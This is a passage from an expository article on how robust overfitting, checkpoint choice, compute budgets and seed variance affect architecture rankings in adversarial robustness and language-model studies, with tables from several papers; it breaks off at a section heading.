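The invented curves always fall. Ordinary training behaves roughly the same way, since extra epochs rarely do much harm, but in adversarial training they can do a lot. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) named this problem robust overfitting in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, cutting the learning rate after 100 epochs and again after 150. Its robust error, the share of images it got wrong under attack, fell to 43.2% shortly after the first cut but rose to 51.4% by the end of training, even though the training loss kept falling.

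The same thing happened on other datasets, including SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers:

| Dataset | Perturbation limit | Lowest robust error | Robust error at the end | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% | 6.6 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 8.2 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 6.7 points |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% | 22.8 points |

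This made some training methods look better than they were. The TRADES loss had a reported robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10, which many researchers saw as a large improvement over standard adversarial training. Rice and colleagues found that this result relied on an early checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved before the end of training. The error rose to 50.6% when they trained TRADES to the end. Standard adversarial training, stopped early and tested with the same architecture and attack, had an error of 42.3%. They concluded that early stopping alone could match the gains of almost all the newer methods.

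Gowal and colleagues think this is overstated. When they stopped both methods early and used stronger attacks, TRADES still led standard training by 1.11 points on CIFAR-10 and by 1.04 with extra images. These leads are more than four times the standard deviation between seeds, so TRADES probably helps. But comparing TRADES at its best checkpoint with standard training at its last would have shown a lead of about 8 points, most of it due to the stopping rule.

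The same problem can arise when two architectures are trained with the same stopping rule. A design that learns faster may peak earlier, spend more of a fixed number of epochs overfitting, and finish behind even though its best checkpoint was ahead. The modified WideResNet's lead of 0.38 points is less than 5% of the 8.2 points that Rice and colleagues' network lost, so a slight difference in overfitting between two networks could create or hide a lead of that size.

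Rice and colleagues' experiments with WideResNets of different widths suggest that the choice of checkpoint can change a ranking. Robust error at the best checkpoints kept falling as the networks got wider, but at the end of training it rose over some range of widths before falling again. Some pairs of networks therefore probably rank in the opposite order at the best and final checkpoints.

Early stopping helps, but it requires a way to choose the checkpoint. Choosing the one with the best test score overstates any design's robustness, because the highest of many scores is partly due to luck with those test images. When Rice and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, the best checkpoint on the test set had an error of 46.7%, and the one they chose using 1,000 held-out training images had 46.9%. The difference is 20 images, more than half of the 38-image lead. This bias may not cancel out between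 two designs, because a network whose score fluctuates more from epoch to epoch gains more from picking the best checkpoint. Over the last five epochs, the standard deviation of the score was 0.4 points in Rice and colleagues' standard CIFAR-10 run and 4.3 points when they added unlabelled images to the training of a ResNet-18.

Stopping early doesn't make the planned length of training irrelevant, because the learning-rate schedule still depends on it. Gowal and colleagues trained WideResNet-28-10 for different numbers of epochs, adjusted the schedule each time and chose checkpoints with separate validation images:

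| Epochs | Robust accuracy, CIFAR-10 only | Robust accuracy, 500,000 extra images |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 47.25% | – |
| 100 | 49.89% | 53.20% |
| 200 | 50.80% | 57.37% |
| 400 | 50.16% | 58.41% |
| 800 | – | 56.98% |

The best training length was 200 epochs without the extra images and 400 with them. If the best length also differs between architectures, training them all for the same number of epochs favours one of them.

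The networks at the top of the CIFAR-10 leaderboard are probably less affected. Wang and colleagues trained their network on each of its 50 million synthetic images about twice, and Bartoldson and colleagues used most of theirs once or twice. Gowal and colleagues found that averaging the weights over many training steps kept robust accuracy near its peak for about 25 epochs, so the exact stopping point matters less.

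### A scaling law for adversarial training

With so many synthetic images available, the question becomes how to divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger network and more images. Bartoldson and colleagues studied this by training eight WideResNets, with 6 million to 316 million weights, on 5 million to 100 million images. The images came from seven versions of their image generators, which differed in quality. The team then fitted a formula for the loss on attacked test images:

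$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B'}{D^{\beta}}+E'$$

The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the number of training images grows. The last term is a floor that a larger network or more images can't lower. B′ and E′ depend on the quality of the synthetic images. For the team's best generator, the fitted values are approximately A = 6.69, α = 0.24, B′ = 7.5, β = 0.23 and E′ = 0.56. The formula also gave accurate predictions for two sets of images that the team had left out of the fit.

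Because α and β are almost equal, the best use of extra computation is to increase network size and the number of images at about the same rate. By this standard, Wang and colleagues' WideResNet-70-16 was too large for its budget. All three versions of the scaling law that the team fitted give this result.

To test the prediction, the team trained WideResNet-82-8, which has under a third as many weights, with the same FLOPs. By the formula for FLOPs, that is enough to train on about 340 million images. This is the smaller network that beat Wang and colleagues' on the leaderboard, 71.59% to 70.69%.

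The fitted law also shows how much the kind of budget matters. According to the team's own conversion, a loss that is 0.01 lower corresponds to about 0.75 points more robust accuracy. For these two networks, the law predicts:

| Held equal | Loss of WideResNet-70-16 | Loss of WideResNet-82-8 | Predicted leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images (100 million each) | 0.733 | 0.755 | WideResNet-70-16, by 1.6 points |
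| FLOPs (100 million and 340 million images) | 0.733 | 0.728 | WideResNet-82-8, by 0.4 points |

The larger network should do better if both are trained on the same number of images, and the smaller one if both use the same amount of computation. These predictions are somewhat less certain because the team left runs of small networks on large datasets out of the main fit, since the smallest networks did worse than the formula predicted. An alternative fit that includes these runs changes each predicted lead by less than 0.1 points.

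The smaller network's actual lead of 0.90 points is about twice the prediction, so the division of computation may explain only part of it. WideResNet-82-8 also trained on a more varied set of images, with a learning rate and batch size that the team had tuned for large datasets. It is deeper and narrower too, and the law does not include shape. There was only one run of each network, so some of the lead could be luck.

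Small departures from the best network size matter little. The team calculates that a network half as large can reach the same loss with only about 10% more computation if it trains on more images. With perfect synthetic images, robust accuracy under the law levels off at about 90%, and getting there would take roughly 10^30 FLOPs, hundreds of millions of times what the team's best network used. They conclude that real progress needs better algorithms and architectures. The law can't be used to identify those architectures, because it covers only WideResNets on CIFAR-10. A different design would have its own constants, and its curve could cross the WideResNet curve.

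### How much is extra compute worth?

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, took a broader but rougher approach. They trained 320 WideResNets on CIFAR-10 with different sizes, losses, activation functions, numbers of attack steps and numbers of epochs, with and without a million synthetic images. They sorted the runs into 19 groups by FLOPs, took the best AutoAttack score in each group and fitted a curve:

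$$\text{accuracy}=50.86\times\mathrm{FLOPs}^{0.01}$$

Under this fit, doubling the computation multiplies accuracy by 2^0.01, or about 1.007, which near 70% is a gain of about half a point. The exponent is rounded to two decimal places, so the unrounded value could be anywhere from 0.005 to 0.015, and the gain from 0.24 to 0.73 points. Applying the fit near 70% is also an extrapolation, because the team's best model reached only 60.14%.

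The true exponent may be higher. For one of their most compute-intensive runs, Debenedetti and colleagues copied a WideResNet-70-16 configuration from a later paper by Gowal's team. That paper had reported 63.58%, but they got 59.92% and couldn't find the cause, even after checking their code and settings carefully. If all their most compute-intensive runs fell short like this, the fitted curve would be too flat. They also never used more than a million synthetic images, while Bartoldson and colleagues increased the number of images along with the size of the network. When Bartoldson and colleagues went from WideResNet-82-8 to WideResNet-94-16, they used about seven times the computation and robust accuracy rose by 2.12 points, or about 0.8 points per doubling.

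The failed reproduction also shows that the details of a training recipe can matter much more than the amount of compute. According to Debenedetti and colleagues' fit, making up the missing 3.66 points would take several hundred times as much compute, or about 50 times as much if the exponent is the highest value that rounds to 0.01. The team trained each configuration only once and used some of the test images to choose checkpoints, but neither is likely to explain a gap of that size.

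The modified WideResNet's lead of 0.38 points is equivalent to about 1.7 times as much computation if each doubling adds half a point, and about 1.4 times as much if each doubling adds 0.8 points. RobustBench doesn't account for training computation, and two networks of the same depth and width can still differ in FLOPs if one has extra components. A reader of the leaderboard therefore can't rule out that the modified design leads only because it used more computation.

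Some recent scaling studies address different questions. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) finds that the attack success rate falls by about 4 points each time the number of parameters doubles. However, it compares existing image models that were trained very differently, and that figure comes from random perturbations, masks and corruptions rather than a search for the worst perturbation. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) covers adversarial training, but of text classifiers, and it trains the smallest model for 60 rounds and the largest for only 5 to keep the computation similar.

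### The case for a fixed budget

Comparisons at a single budget are still useful. Someone with four graphics processors and two weeks wants to know which design will be more robust after those two weeks, and it doesn't matter for that decision if the two curves cross at a hundred times the budget. Most teams also lack the computing time to trace a whole curve. Debenedetti and colleagues report that a single 400-epoch run of a large WideResNet takes more than 16 days on four processors.

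A cheap comparison can also predict the result of an expensive one. For *RobArch*, Peng and colleagues trained over 150 networks on ImageNet. Most of them got only fast adversarial training, a single-step method that takes 15 epochs. To check whether this gives the right order, the team retrained three networks with standard adversarial training. These were ResNet-50, the finished RobArch-S and an intermediate version:

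| Network | Fast training, PGD-10 | Standard training, PGD-10 | Standard training, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 30.43% | 39.66% | 34.96% |
| Intermediate version | 36.61% | 45.67% | 41.44% |
| RobArch-S | 39.88% | 48.19% | 44.14% |

The order is the same in every column, and the first gap barely changes (6.18 points with fast training and 6.01 with standard training, both under PGD-10). This is good evidence that fast training can identify large improvements within one family of designs, but much weaker evidence that it can identify small ones. The gap between the intermediate version and RobArch-S shrank from 3.27 to 2.52 points, a change about twice the size of the 0.38-point lead.

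The fast recipe can give badly misleading comparisons between architecture families. With fast training, ConvNeXt-T scored 10.51% under PGD-10, 20 points below ResNet-50, and the transformer Swin-T scored 18.49%. Peng and colleagues suggest that the optimizer and learning rate didn't suit these networks. With Singh and colleagues' longer recipe, a version of ConvNeXt-T reached 49.5% under AutoAttack, well above any of the three networks in the table.

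## Do language-model comparisons meet the same problems?

Language-model designers also train competing architectures on a fixed budget and compare their scores. They test ordinary skills, such as answering questions, rather than adversarial robustness, so their results can't show which image classifier is harder to fool. Their work is useful here because several of them measured how much the budget and the seed affect a comparison.

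A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The first and longest stage of its training, called pretraining, uses a huge collection of text, and researchers usually state the budget in tokens. They score the model on a set of benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions about facts and everyday situations, and report the average. Averaging reduces noise. If 13 benchmarks had independent random errors of the same size, their average would vary about 28% (1/√13) as much as a single benchmark. The real reduction may be smaller because all the scores come from one set of weights.

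### Eight seeds at 100 billion tokens

In Part 4.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) compared transformers with three kinds of linear model. A transformer can access every earlier token. A linear model keeps a memory of fixed size and updates it with each new token, so the computation per token doesn't grow with the length of the text. All the models had 1.3 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens, a common scale for academic studies.

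To measure the noise, Allen-Zhu trained a standard transformer, Llama, with eight random seeds. Its scores varied by up to 4 points on LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage), 3 points on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) and 9 points on FDA (finding facts in documents). Most differences between the tuned architectures were smaller than this variation, and Allen-Zhu counted only larger ones as meaningful.

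For a single benchmark, that rule is about right. If the noise follows a bell curve, the gap between the best and worst of eight runs averages about 2.8 standard deviations, and two single runs of equally good designs differ by more than that about 5% of the time. But only Llama was run with eight seeds, and the other architectures might vary more or less.

The tuning budgets also differed slightly. Allen-Zhu reported each model's best score on each benchmark over two learning rates for Llama and three for the linear models. The best of three equally good runs is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of two is 0.56 above. On LAMBADA, where the standard deviation is probably about 1.4 points, the extra learning rate would raise the linear models' scores by about 0.4 points on average, even if the choice of learning rate had no real effect.

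Some differences were large enough to see. For example, transformers were clearly better at finding information in a text. But the Canon layer, a new component that had helped transformers in small synthetic tests, gave no clear gain.

### The same component at a trillion tokens

A Canon layer gives each token direct access to the three tokens before it. If h_t is the list of numbers that represents token t inside the network, the layer replaces it with

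$$h'_t=h_t+\sum_{j=0}^{3}w_j\odot h_{t-j}$$

where j counts back from the current token, training sets the weights w_j, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. These layers add at most 0.15% to a transformer's parameters.

Allen-Zhu (2025), in Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models*, tested them in 64 new runs, with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters and 1 to 2 trillion tokens. Sixteen runs compared Llama with and without Canon layers, and the rest compared linear models. The table shows the average accuracy of the transformers on 13 benchmarks:

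| Parameters | Tokens | Llama | Llama with Canon layers | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 1 trillion | 57.7% | 58.9% | 1.2 points |
| 1.3 billion | 2 trillion | 57.7% | 58.7% | 1.0 points |
| 3 billion | 1 trillion | 62.3% | 63.8% | 1.5 points |
| 8 billion | 1 trillion | 66.9% | 67.7% | 0.8 points |

Each entry uses the better of two learning rates for each benchmark, so it can combine results from two runs. Among individual runs, the worst with Canon layers still beat the best without them in all four settings, by 0.6 to 1.3 points.

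Within each setting, both designs had the same depth and width and were trained on the same text in the same order. Allen-Zhu searched a wide range of learning rates and then trained both designs at the two best. To check that the baseline was well tuned, he compared the 8-billion-parameter Llama with a similar model that Nvidia had trained on the same data for the same number of tokens. Llama scored 2.5 points higher on the ten benchmarks they shared. That is three times the gain from Canon layers at this size, so a baseline as weak as Nvidia's could have made them look far better than they are.

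Allen-Zhu varied the learning rate rather than the seed because a single 8-billion-parameter run costs about $100,000. Unlike a second seed, a second learning rate also helps to show whether the best rate lies inside the range tested. Varying the rate probably captures much of the seed variance too, if language models are as sensitive to tiny changes as Jordan's image classifiers were.

The design with Canon layers won all eight pairs of runs with the same learning rate. If the two designs were equally good and the pairs independent, that would happen once in 256 times. This is strong evidence of a real gain across these settings. The size of the gain at 8 billion parameters is much less certain, because each design had only two runs there.

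The gain also can't be attributed to Canon layers alone, because the new version of Llama applied its usual encoding of word positions to only a quarter of the numbers in each attention head, and the main comparison doesn't separate the two changes. The models trained on equal numbers of tokens but not for equal time, since Canon layers slowed training by 12–14% in the first implementation and by 2–3% in a later one. They still seem worthwhile, because the 8-billion-parameter model reached the baseline's final score on MMLU, a test of knowledge and problem solving, with about 28% fewer tokens.

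Allen-Zhu helped design the component he is testing, and he ran the experiments himself. His code, results and transformer weights are public, so others can check the scores. But an independent team would have to retrain the models to rule out choices that happened to favour Canon layers.

The larger runs used at least ten times as many tokens and better data, and Allen-Zhu can't tell which made the gain visible. He argues that the earlier experiment wasn't sensitive enough to detect it. That is plausible, but he didn't measure seed variance at a trillion tokens, so we can't tell whether the noise shrank or the gain grew with training. If the gain grew, the two designs really were closer at 100 billion tokens.

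### What the average missed

The best linear models scored at least as high as transformers on average across the 13 benchmarks. With Canon layers, two of the three kinds of linear model beat the improved Llama at every size. Allen-Zhu then gave all the models a simple retrieval test. The input lists five people's birth years, separated by unrelated Wikipedia text, and the model has to give the first person's birth year.

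With no extra text, every model scored at least 99.1%. With 500 tokens of extra text, the transformers still scored at least 99.5%, while the linear models scored between 72% and 98%. In one pair of 8-billion-parameter models trained at the same learning rate, the linear model led by 0.8 points on the benchmark average (67.9% to 67.1%). But with 2,000 tokens of extra text, it found the right year 68.2% of the time, compared with 98.2% for the transformer.

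The linear models had more than enough memory for five names and dates, and at the two smaller sizes they had trained on longer texts than the transformers had. Allen-Zhu concludes that the linear models learn this skill more slowly. The standard benchmarks missed the problem because they mostly test knowledge stored in the weights.

Even a retrieval test can miss a difference between two designs if it is too easy or too hard. When the fact to find was an artificial sentence about a "magic number", which stands out from ordinary text, every model scored at least 99.4% with 500 tokens of background. A harder test gave the birth years of three people, said that three others were each born in the same year as one of the first three, and asked for the birth year of one of those others. Nearly every model scored close to the 33.3% expected from guessing.

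### A lead that belonged to seed 42

A much smaller study shows how convincing a chance result can look. Abu Ayyash (2026), in *Three-Phase Transformer*, divides the list of numbers for each token into three equal parts and rotates them by angles 120° apart, by analogy with three-phase electric power. To test whether three parts are better than one, he trained both versions with 123 million parameters and compared their perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better.

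With seed 42, the three-part version finished 0.10 ahead and led at all 30 checkpoints. At 5.5 million parameters, the one-part version had won by 0.27, so Abu Ayyash suggested that the three-part structure helps larger models to generalize. He then trained both versions with two more seeds:

| Seed | Three parts | One part | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 16.06 | 16.17 | Three parts, by 0.10 |
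| 1 | 16.24 | 16.11 | One part, by 0.13 |
| 100 | 16.21 | 16.01 | One part, by 0.21 |

On average, the one-part version leads by 0.08, with a 95% interval from −0.32 to 0.48. Seed 42 was the best of the three seeds for one version and the worst for the other. Abu Ayyash withdrew the claim that three parts are best at this size.

The 30 checkpoints added little evidence because they all came from the same two runs. Allen-Zhu recommends comparing whole training curves, since MMLU scores can move by 2 or 3 points from one checkpoint to the next. This protects against comparing models at a checkpoint where one happens to score well, but a run with a lucky seed can stay ahead throughout training.

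The three-part model's lead over an ordinary transformer is much larger, 16.06 to 17.31. Abu Ayyash trained that baseline only with seed 42, but the lead is 13 times the standard deviation of the three-part model's scores, so chance is unlikely to explain it. A more serious concern is that the baseline multiplies its token embeddings (the numbers that first represent each token) by about 28, which may account for some of the lead. When Abu Ayyash removed a similar multiplier from his own design, together with a setting that cancelled it out, perplexity in the small model improved by 0.43.

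The same paper reports that one component, which normalizes each part separately, was harmful after 2,000 steps and slightly helpful after 20,000. This would be another ranking that depends on the training budget, but the evidence is weak. The harm of 1.91 at 2,000 steps is an average over 32 pairs of designs, many of which did badly for other reasons. In the two pairs that Abu Ayyash trained for longer, the component raised perplexity by 0.02 and 0.07 at 2,000 steps and lowered it by about 0.02 at 20,000. Differences that small could easily be noise.

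### When a gain survives new seeds

Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, studied a change in how training starts, not a change of architecture. Before ordinary pretraining, their models spent 500 steps on artificial sequences of matching brackets. The team repeated its most important comparison with three seeds, using models with 3 billion parameters and 21 billion tokens of ordinary text:

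| Seed | Baseline, average of benchmarks | Gain from bracket training | Gain on a grammar test | Change in loss on a retrieval test (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.4% | 1.9 points | −0.3 points | −0.073 |
| 2 | 54.0% | 1.9 points | 0.1 points | 0.014 |
| 3 | 54.5% | 1.7 points | 0.9 points | −0.040 |

The baseline moved by about 0.5 points, but the gain hardly changed. Even with only three seeds, the 95% interval for the gain is about 1.5 to 2.2 points.

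The gain is steadier than the baseline because the two models in each pair had the same architecture and differed only in their starting weights. Some of the random variation in a run therefore affected both models and cancelled out. Abu Ayyash also compared models with the same seed, but the differences between them varied slightly more than they would for unrelated runs. Using the same seed for two different architectures doesn't guarantee that chance will affect them in the same way.

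The other two columns are less stable. Yamaguchi and colleagues argue that bracket training helps by improving long-distance retrieval, not by teaching grammar. In their main experiments, retrieval improved in all 12 combinations of model size and training data. But with seed 2, retrieval got slightly worse, while the average gain from bracket training was still 1.9 points. The gain is well established for this setup, but the explanation needs to be tested with more seeds.

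### One bad run in three

Seed variance can also be much larger than sampling error. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned existing language models to reason in Greek, training them further on new examples. One configuration, run with three seeds, scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on the same 1,000 questions. They put the sampling error at ±3.4 points and describe training variance as roughly twice as large. In comparable units, the standard deviation between runs was 4.4 points, and the standard error from the choice of questions was about 1.7.

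Most of that spread comes from a single run. The low-scoring model left out the requested final answer line 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two. It also did much worse on logic questions. This looks more like an occasional failure than ordinary variation around an average, so the standard deviation is a poor summary. The team calculates that the true standard deviation could be anywhere from 2.3 to 27.7 points.

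The extra runs changed what the team could claim, because the differences it had been interpreting between training datasets and recipes all came from single runs and were smaller than the 7.7-point gap between these seeds.

### No difference, or no power to detect one?

In any of these comparisons, researchers can mistake noise for a gain, as with the three-part transformer at seed 42. They can also call two designs equal when the experiment was too noisy to detect a difference.

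The second error depends on statistical power, the chance that an experiment detects an effect of a given size. Suppose a new component adds 1 point on a benchmark where single runs have a standard deviation of 1.4 points, as on LAMBADA in Allen-Zhu's smaller study. Comparing one run of each design would give a significant result only about 8% of the time, so most such experiments would miss a real improvement.

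Kirouane and Petrocheilos use a standard formula for the number of runs each design needs. For a 90% chance of detecting a true difference Δ at the 5% level, when single runs have standard deviation s, it is

$$n\approx 2\left(\frac{(1.96+1.28)\,s}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

The table applies it to the levels of noise in three of these studies:

| Standard deviation between runs | Runs per design to detect 0.4 points | To detect 1 point | To detect 3 points |
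|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 points (Yamaguchi and colleagues' benchmark average) | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| 1.4 points (LAMBADA in Allen-Zhu's smaller study) | about 260 | about 40 | 5 |
| 4.4 points (Kirouane and Petrocheilos) | about 2,500 | about 400 | about 45 |

These numbers are only as reliable as the estimate of s. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate that they would need 11 runs per design for the largest effect they had seen, 6.3 points. They would need 3 runs if their standard deviation were at its lowest plausible value, and about 400 if it were at its highest.

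The same paper also makes the second error. The team trained one model on the 15,607 examples with the best-structured reasoning and another on 15,607 random ones. The models scored 69.5% and 69.0%, and the team concluded that data selection "does nothing". If single runs vary by 4.4 points here too, the 95% interval for the difference extends about 12 points either side of 0.5, so selection could help a great deal or do serious harm.

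To show that two designs are practically equal, researchers need to decide how large a difference would matter and then show that the interval around the measured difference excludes anything larger. Allen-Zhu warns that when two architectures score within a point of each other, the honest conclusion is often that "this experiment cannot tell them apart". Yet he also says that, with Canon layers, a simple linear model called GLA5 matches a more elaborate one called GDN2. Their benchmark averages are within 0.3 points at all three model sizes and their training losses are nearly the same, which is better evidence than a single close score. But without repeated seeds, those differences have no intervals, and the two models don't match on every skill. In the birth-year test with 2,000 tokens of extra text, the 3-billion-parameter version of GLA5 scored 71.4% and that of GDN2 scored 54.9%.

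## Which architecture effects on robustness have held up?

Some effects of architecture on adversarial robustness are larger than the noise, and more than one team has found them. The best evidence comes from studies that changed one part of a network at a time or repeated a comparison under several training recipes.

### Wiring in 6,466 small networks

Jung, Lukasik and Keuper attacked every network in a standard collection (*Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*, 2023). Each network stacks copies of a small unit, called a cell, with six internal connections. Each connection can be a 1×1 convolution, a 3×3 convolution, an average over neighbouring positions, a direct copy or nothing, which gives 5^6, or 15,625, possible cells. Of these, 6,466 are really different.

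In 408 of these networks, the cell has exactly two 3×3 convolutions and no 1×1 convolutions, so all 408 have the same number of weights. Their average accuracy under attack ranged from 20% to 41%. Most of the 20 best ran convolutions one after another, and none had a convolution directly between the cell's input and its output.

This range comes from networks trained without adversarial examples, so we can infer little from it about the networks on the leaderboard. The scores are averages over four attacks and perturbation limits from 0.1/255 to 8/255. AutoAttack reduces the accuracy of the ordinarily trained network on RobustBench to 0.0% at 8/255, so most of the average probably comes from much smaller perturbations or weaker attacks. Some of the range may also reflect differences in clean accuracy, which sets a ceiling on robust accuracy.

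The ranking also depends heavily on the attack. Jung and colleagues searched for the network with the best accuracy under a single-step attack at 1/255. Their best search method found networks that averaged 69.1%, almost the highest score in the collection. Under APGD, a stronger attack used in AutoAttack, the same networks averaged 23.2%, while the best network in the collection scored 54.0%.

### Four changes to ResNet-50

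Peng and colleagues used adversarial training throughout. They developed the changes behind the modified WideResNet by altering ResNet-50 on ImageNet, using fast single-step training.

The team first made ResNet-50 deeper and narrower. A ResNet is divided into stages, and each stage has a depth (its number of blocks) and a width (its number of channels). The team divided width by depth in every stage except the last and averaged the results, which gives a ratio of 32 for ResNet-50. They then trained randomly chosen networks with three to six stages, and the most robust tenth had ratios between about 7.5 and 13.5. The first three stages of the modified ResNet-50 have ratios of 7.2, 9 and 10.8, an average of 9. The team also cut the last stage to a single block. Earlier work had found that a smaller last stage lowers the network's Lipschitz constant, a limit on how much the output can change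 for a given change in the input.

The second change was to the first layers, which shrink the image before the main stages. Many newer networks cut the image into separate patches. The team instead used overlapping convolutions, shrank the image more gradually and increased the number of channels from 64 to 96. They argue that separate patches and abrupt shrinking harm robustness. To test overlap, they moved a 4×4 window across the image in steps of 4, 3, 2 or 1 pixels. Accuracy under PGD was 31.68% with 4-pixel steps, which give no overlap, and rose to 32.41%, 32.83% and 33.20% as the steps got smaller. This supports their explanation, although smaller steps also require more computation in the first layer.

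The third change added squeeze-and-excitation blocks, which are meant to let the network emphasize the channels that matter for a particular image. Each block averages every channel over the whole image, passes the averages through two small layers, and uses the results to scale each channel up or down.

Finally, the team replaced ReLU with SiLU, a smooth function similar to GELU, to give adversarial training more useful gradients.

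| Network (each row adds to the one above) | Weights | PGD-10 accuracy, 4/255 | Standard deviation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 25.7 million | 30.59% | 0.15 points | – |
| New depths and widths | 25.8 million | 33.87% | 0.10 points | 3.28 points |
| Convolutional first stage | 25.9 million | 34.90% | 0.31 points | 1.03 points |
| Squeeze-and-excitation | 26.2 million | 36.43% | 0.17 points | 1.53 points |
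| SiLU | 26.2 million | 39.65% | 0.27 points | 3.22 points |

The team trained each version three times. The smallest gain is more than three times the largest standard deviation, so none of the gains is likely to be due to chance.

The gains depend on the order of the changes. On the original ResNet-50, gradual shrinking alone added 2.49 points and the extra channels alone added 1.47, but together they added only 1.03 after the depths and widths had changed. SiLU, however, added about as much on the original network (3.48 points) as it did at the end of the sequence.

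The final network probably also does more arithmetic than ResNet-50. The same team's RobArch-S, a very similar design, uses 6.3 billion operations per image, compared with 4.1 billion for ResNet-50, according to Singh and colleagues.

Peng and colleagues chose their design on ImageNet, then applied it to other networks and training recipes. They report AutoAttack gains of 1 to 3 points on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The modified design scored higher in all 27 such comparisons in their full results, but only fifteen of the gains were between 1 and 3 points. Ten were smaller and two were larger.

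The reported gains on ImageNet range from 4 to 9 points. Under AutoAttack, they are 9.18 points for ResNet-50, 6.48 for ResNet-101 and 6.94 for a wide ResNet. These are large effects, but ResNet is an old baseline. In Singh and colleagues' list, a ConvNeXt-T that another team trained for 110 epochs scores 44.40%, slightly above RobArch-S at 44.12%.

### Where to put depth and width

A second team's results support the preference for deep, narrow networks. In *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022) trained 343 networks with different numbers of blocks in their three stages, and 512 with different widths. Robustness depended mainly on how depth and width were divided between the stages, and little on their totals. The best networks had a small last stage.

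The team then varied the balance between depth and width while holding FLOPs fixed. Robust accuracy peaked when D/(D + W) was about 0.7, where D is the total number of blocks and W is the sum of the three stages' width multipliers, and fell quickly at higher ratios. WideResNet-28-10 has 12 blocks and three multipliers of 10, so its ratio is only 0.29. A network of 35 ordinary WideResNet blocks with multipliers that add up to 15, a ratio of 0.7, beat WideResNet-70-16 while using an eighth of the FLOPs.

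Huang and colleagues also designed a new block and combined it with this layout. Over three seeds, their smallest network, RobustResNet-A1, averaged 54.42% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, compared with 51.66% for WideResNet-28-10. It uses almost the same number of FLOPs as WideResNet-28-10 and has about half as many weights. The lead of 2.76 points is more than nine times the standard deviation of WideResNet-28-10's scores. At three larger sizes, the leads were between 3.2 and 3.5 points.

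Both designs were trained with the same recipe, but it may have suited the new one better. The recipe set weight decay to 0.0002. In Pang and colleagues' experiments with a different loss, raising weight decay from 0.0002 to 0.0005 improved WideResNet-34-10 by 3.5 points, as much as the new design's lead.

### Does the benefit shrink as training grows?

The modified WideResNet-70-16 leads the plain one by 1.31 points when both train for 400 epochs with 1 million synthetic images, but by only 0.38 points when both train for 2,000 epochs with 50 million. Both comparisons use versions of Wang and colleagues' recipe. The share of errors that the new design removed also fell, from 3.7% to 1.3%, so the lead didn't shrink because the higher score left less room for improvement.

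The baselines are a bigger problem. With 50 million images, the plain network's scores are identical to the ones that Wang and colleagues published. With 1 million, Peng and colleagues' plain networks did worse than Wang and colleagues' networks of the same depth and width, even though the number of images, epochs and batch size were the same:

| Dataset and network | Plain, Wang and colleagues | Plain, Peng and colleagues | Modified | Gain over Peng's baseline | Gain over Wang's baseline |
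|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 28-10 | 63.35% | 61.66% | 65.11% | 3.45 points | 1.76 points |
| CIFAR-10, 70-16 | 65.54% | 65.02% | 66.33% | 1.31 points | 0.79 points |
| CIFAR-100, 28-10 | 35.65% | 34.26% | 37.24% | 2.98 points | 1.59 points |
| CIFAR-100, 70-16 | 38.69% | 37.77% | 38.73% | 0.96 points | 0.04 points |

The two baselines in the first row differ by 14 times the standard deviation over Wang and colleagues' five runs, so the difference isn't due to the seed. The gain in the last row is only four images when measured against the published baseline.

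The activation function may explain part of this difference. Wang and colleagues used SiLU, whereas Peng and colleagues name ReLU as their default. If Peng and colleagues' plain networks in this table used ReLU, the 1.31 points measure all four design changes, including the change of activation function. The 0.38 points measure only the other three, because both networks in that comparison use SiLU.

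The lead over Wang and colleagues' baselines falls from 0.79 points at one budget to 0.38 at the other. If each score comes from a single run with a standard deviation of 0.12 points, the standard error of that change is 0.24 points, so the 0.41-point decline could be due to chance.

The leads in Huang and colleagues' paper also shrink as the recipe gets stronger:

| Training | WideResNet-28-10 | RobustResNet-A1 | Lead |
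|---|---|---|---|
| 100 epochs | 51.66% | 54.42% | 2.8 points |
| 400 epochs, with weight averaging | 57.50% | 59.39% | 1.9 points |
| 400 epochs, with 500,000 extra photographs | 62.80% | 63.70% | 0.9 points |

Here too, the baselines come from different sources. The team trained the first WideResNet itself but took the baseline scores in the other two rows from other papers, whose teams had tuned their training recipes for WideResNet.

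Even with the training length fixed, the lead depends heavily on the loss function. With the 100-epoch recipe, RobustResNet-A1 led by 5.2 points under PGD with standard adversarial training, 2.8 with TRADES and 1.7 with a third loss, MART. In contrast, the gain from Peng and colleagues' modified WideResNet-28-10 grew when the training changed, from 0.31 points with TRADES and no synthetic images to 3.45 with a million of them.

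So the leads tend to be smaller against stronger baselines, but these results can't separate the effect of more training from the effect of a better recipe. To do that, one team would have to train both designs with the same code at several budgets, with several seeds at each.

### A convolutional first stage and unfamiliar attacks

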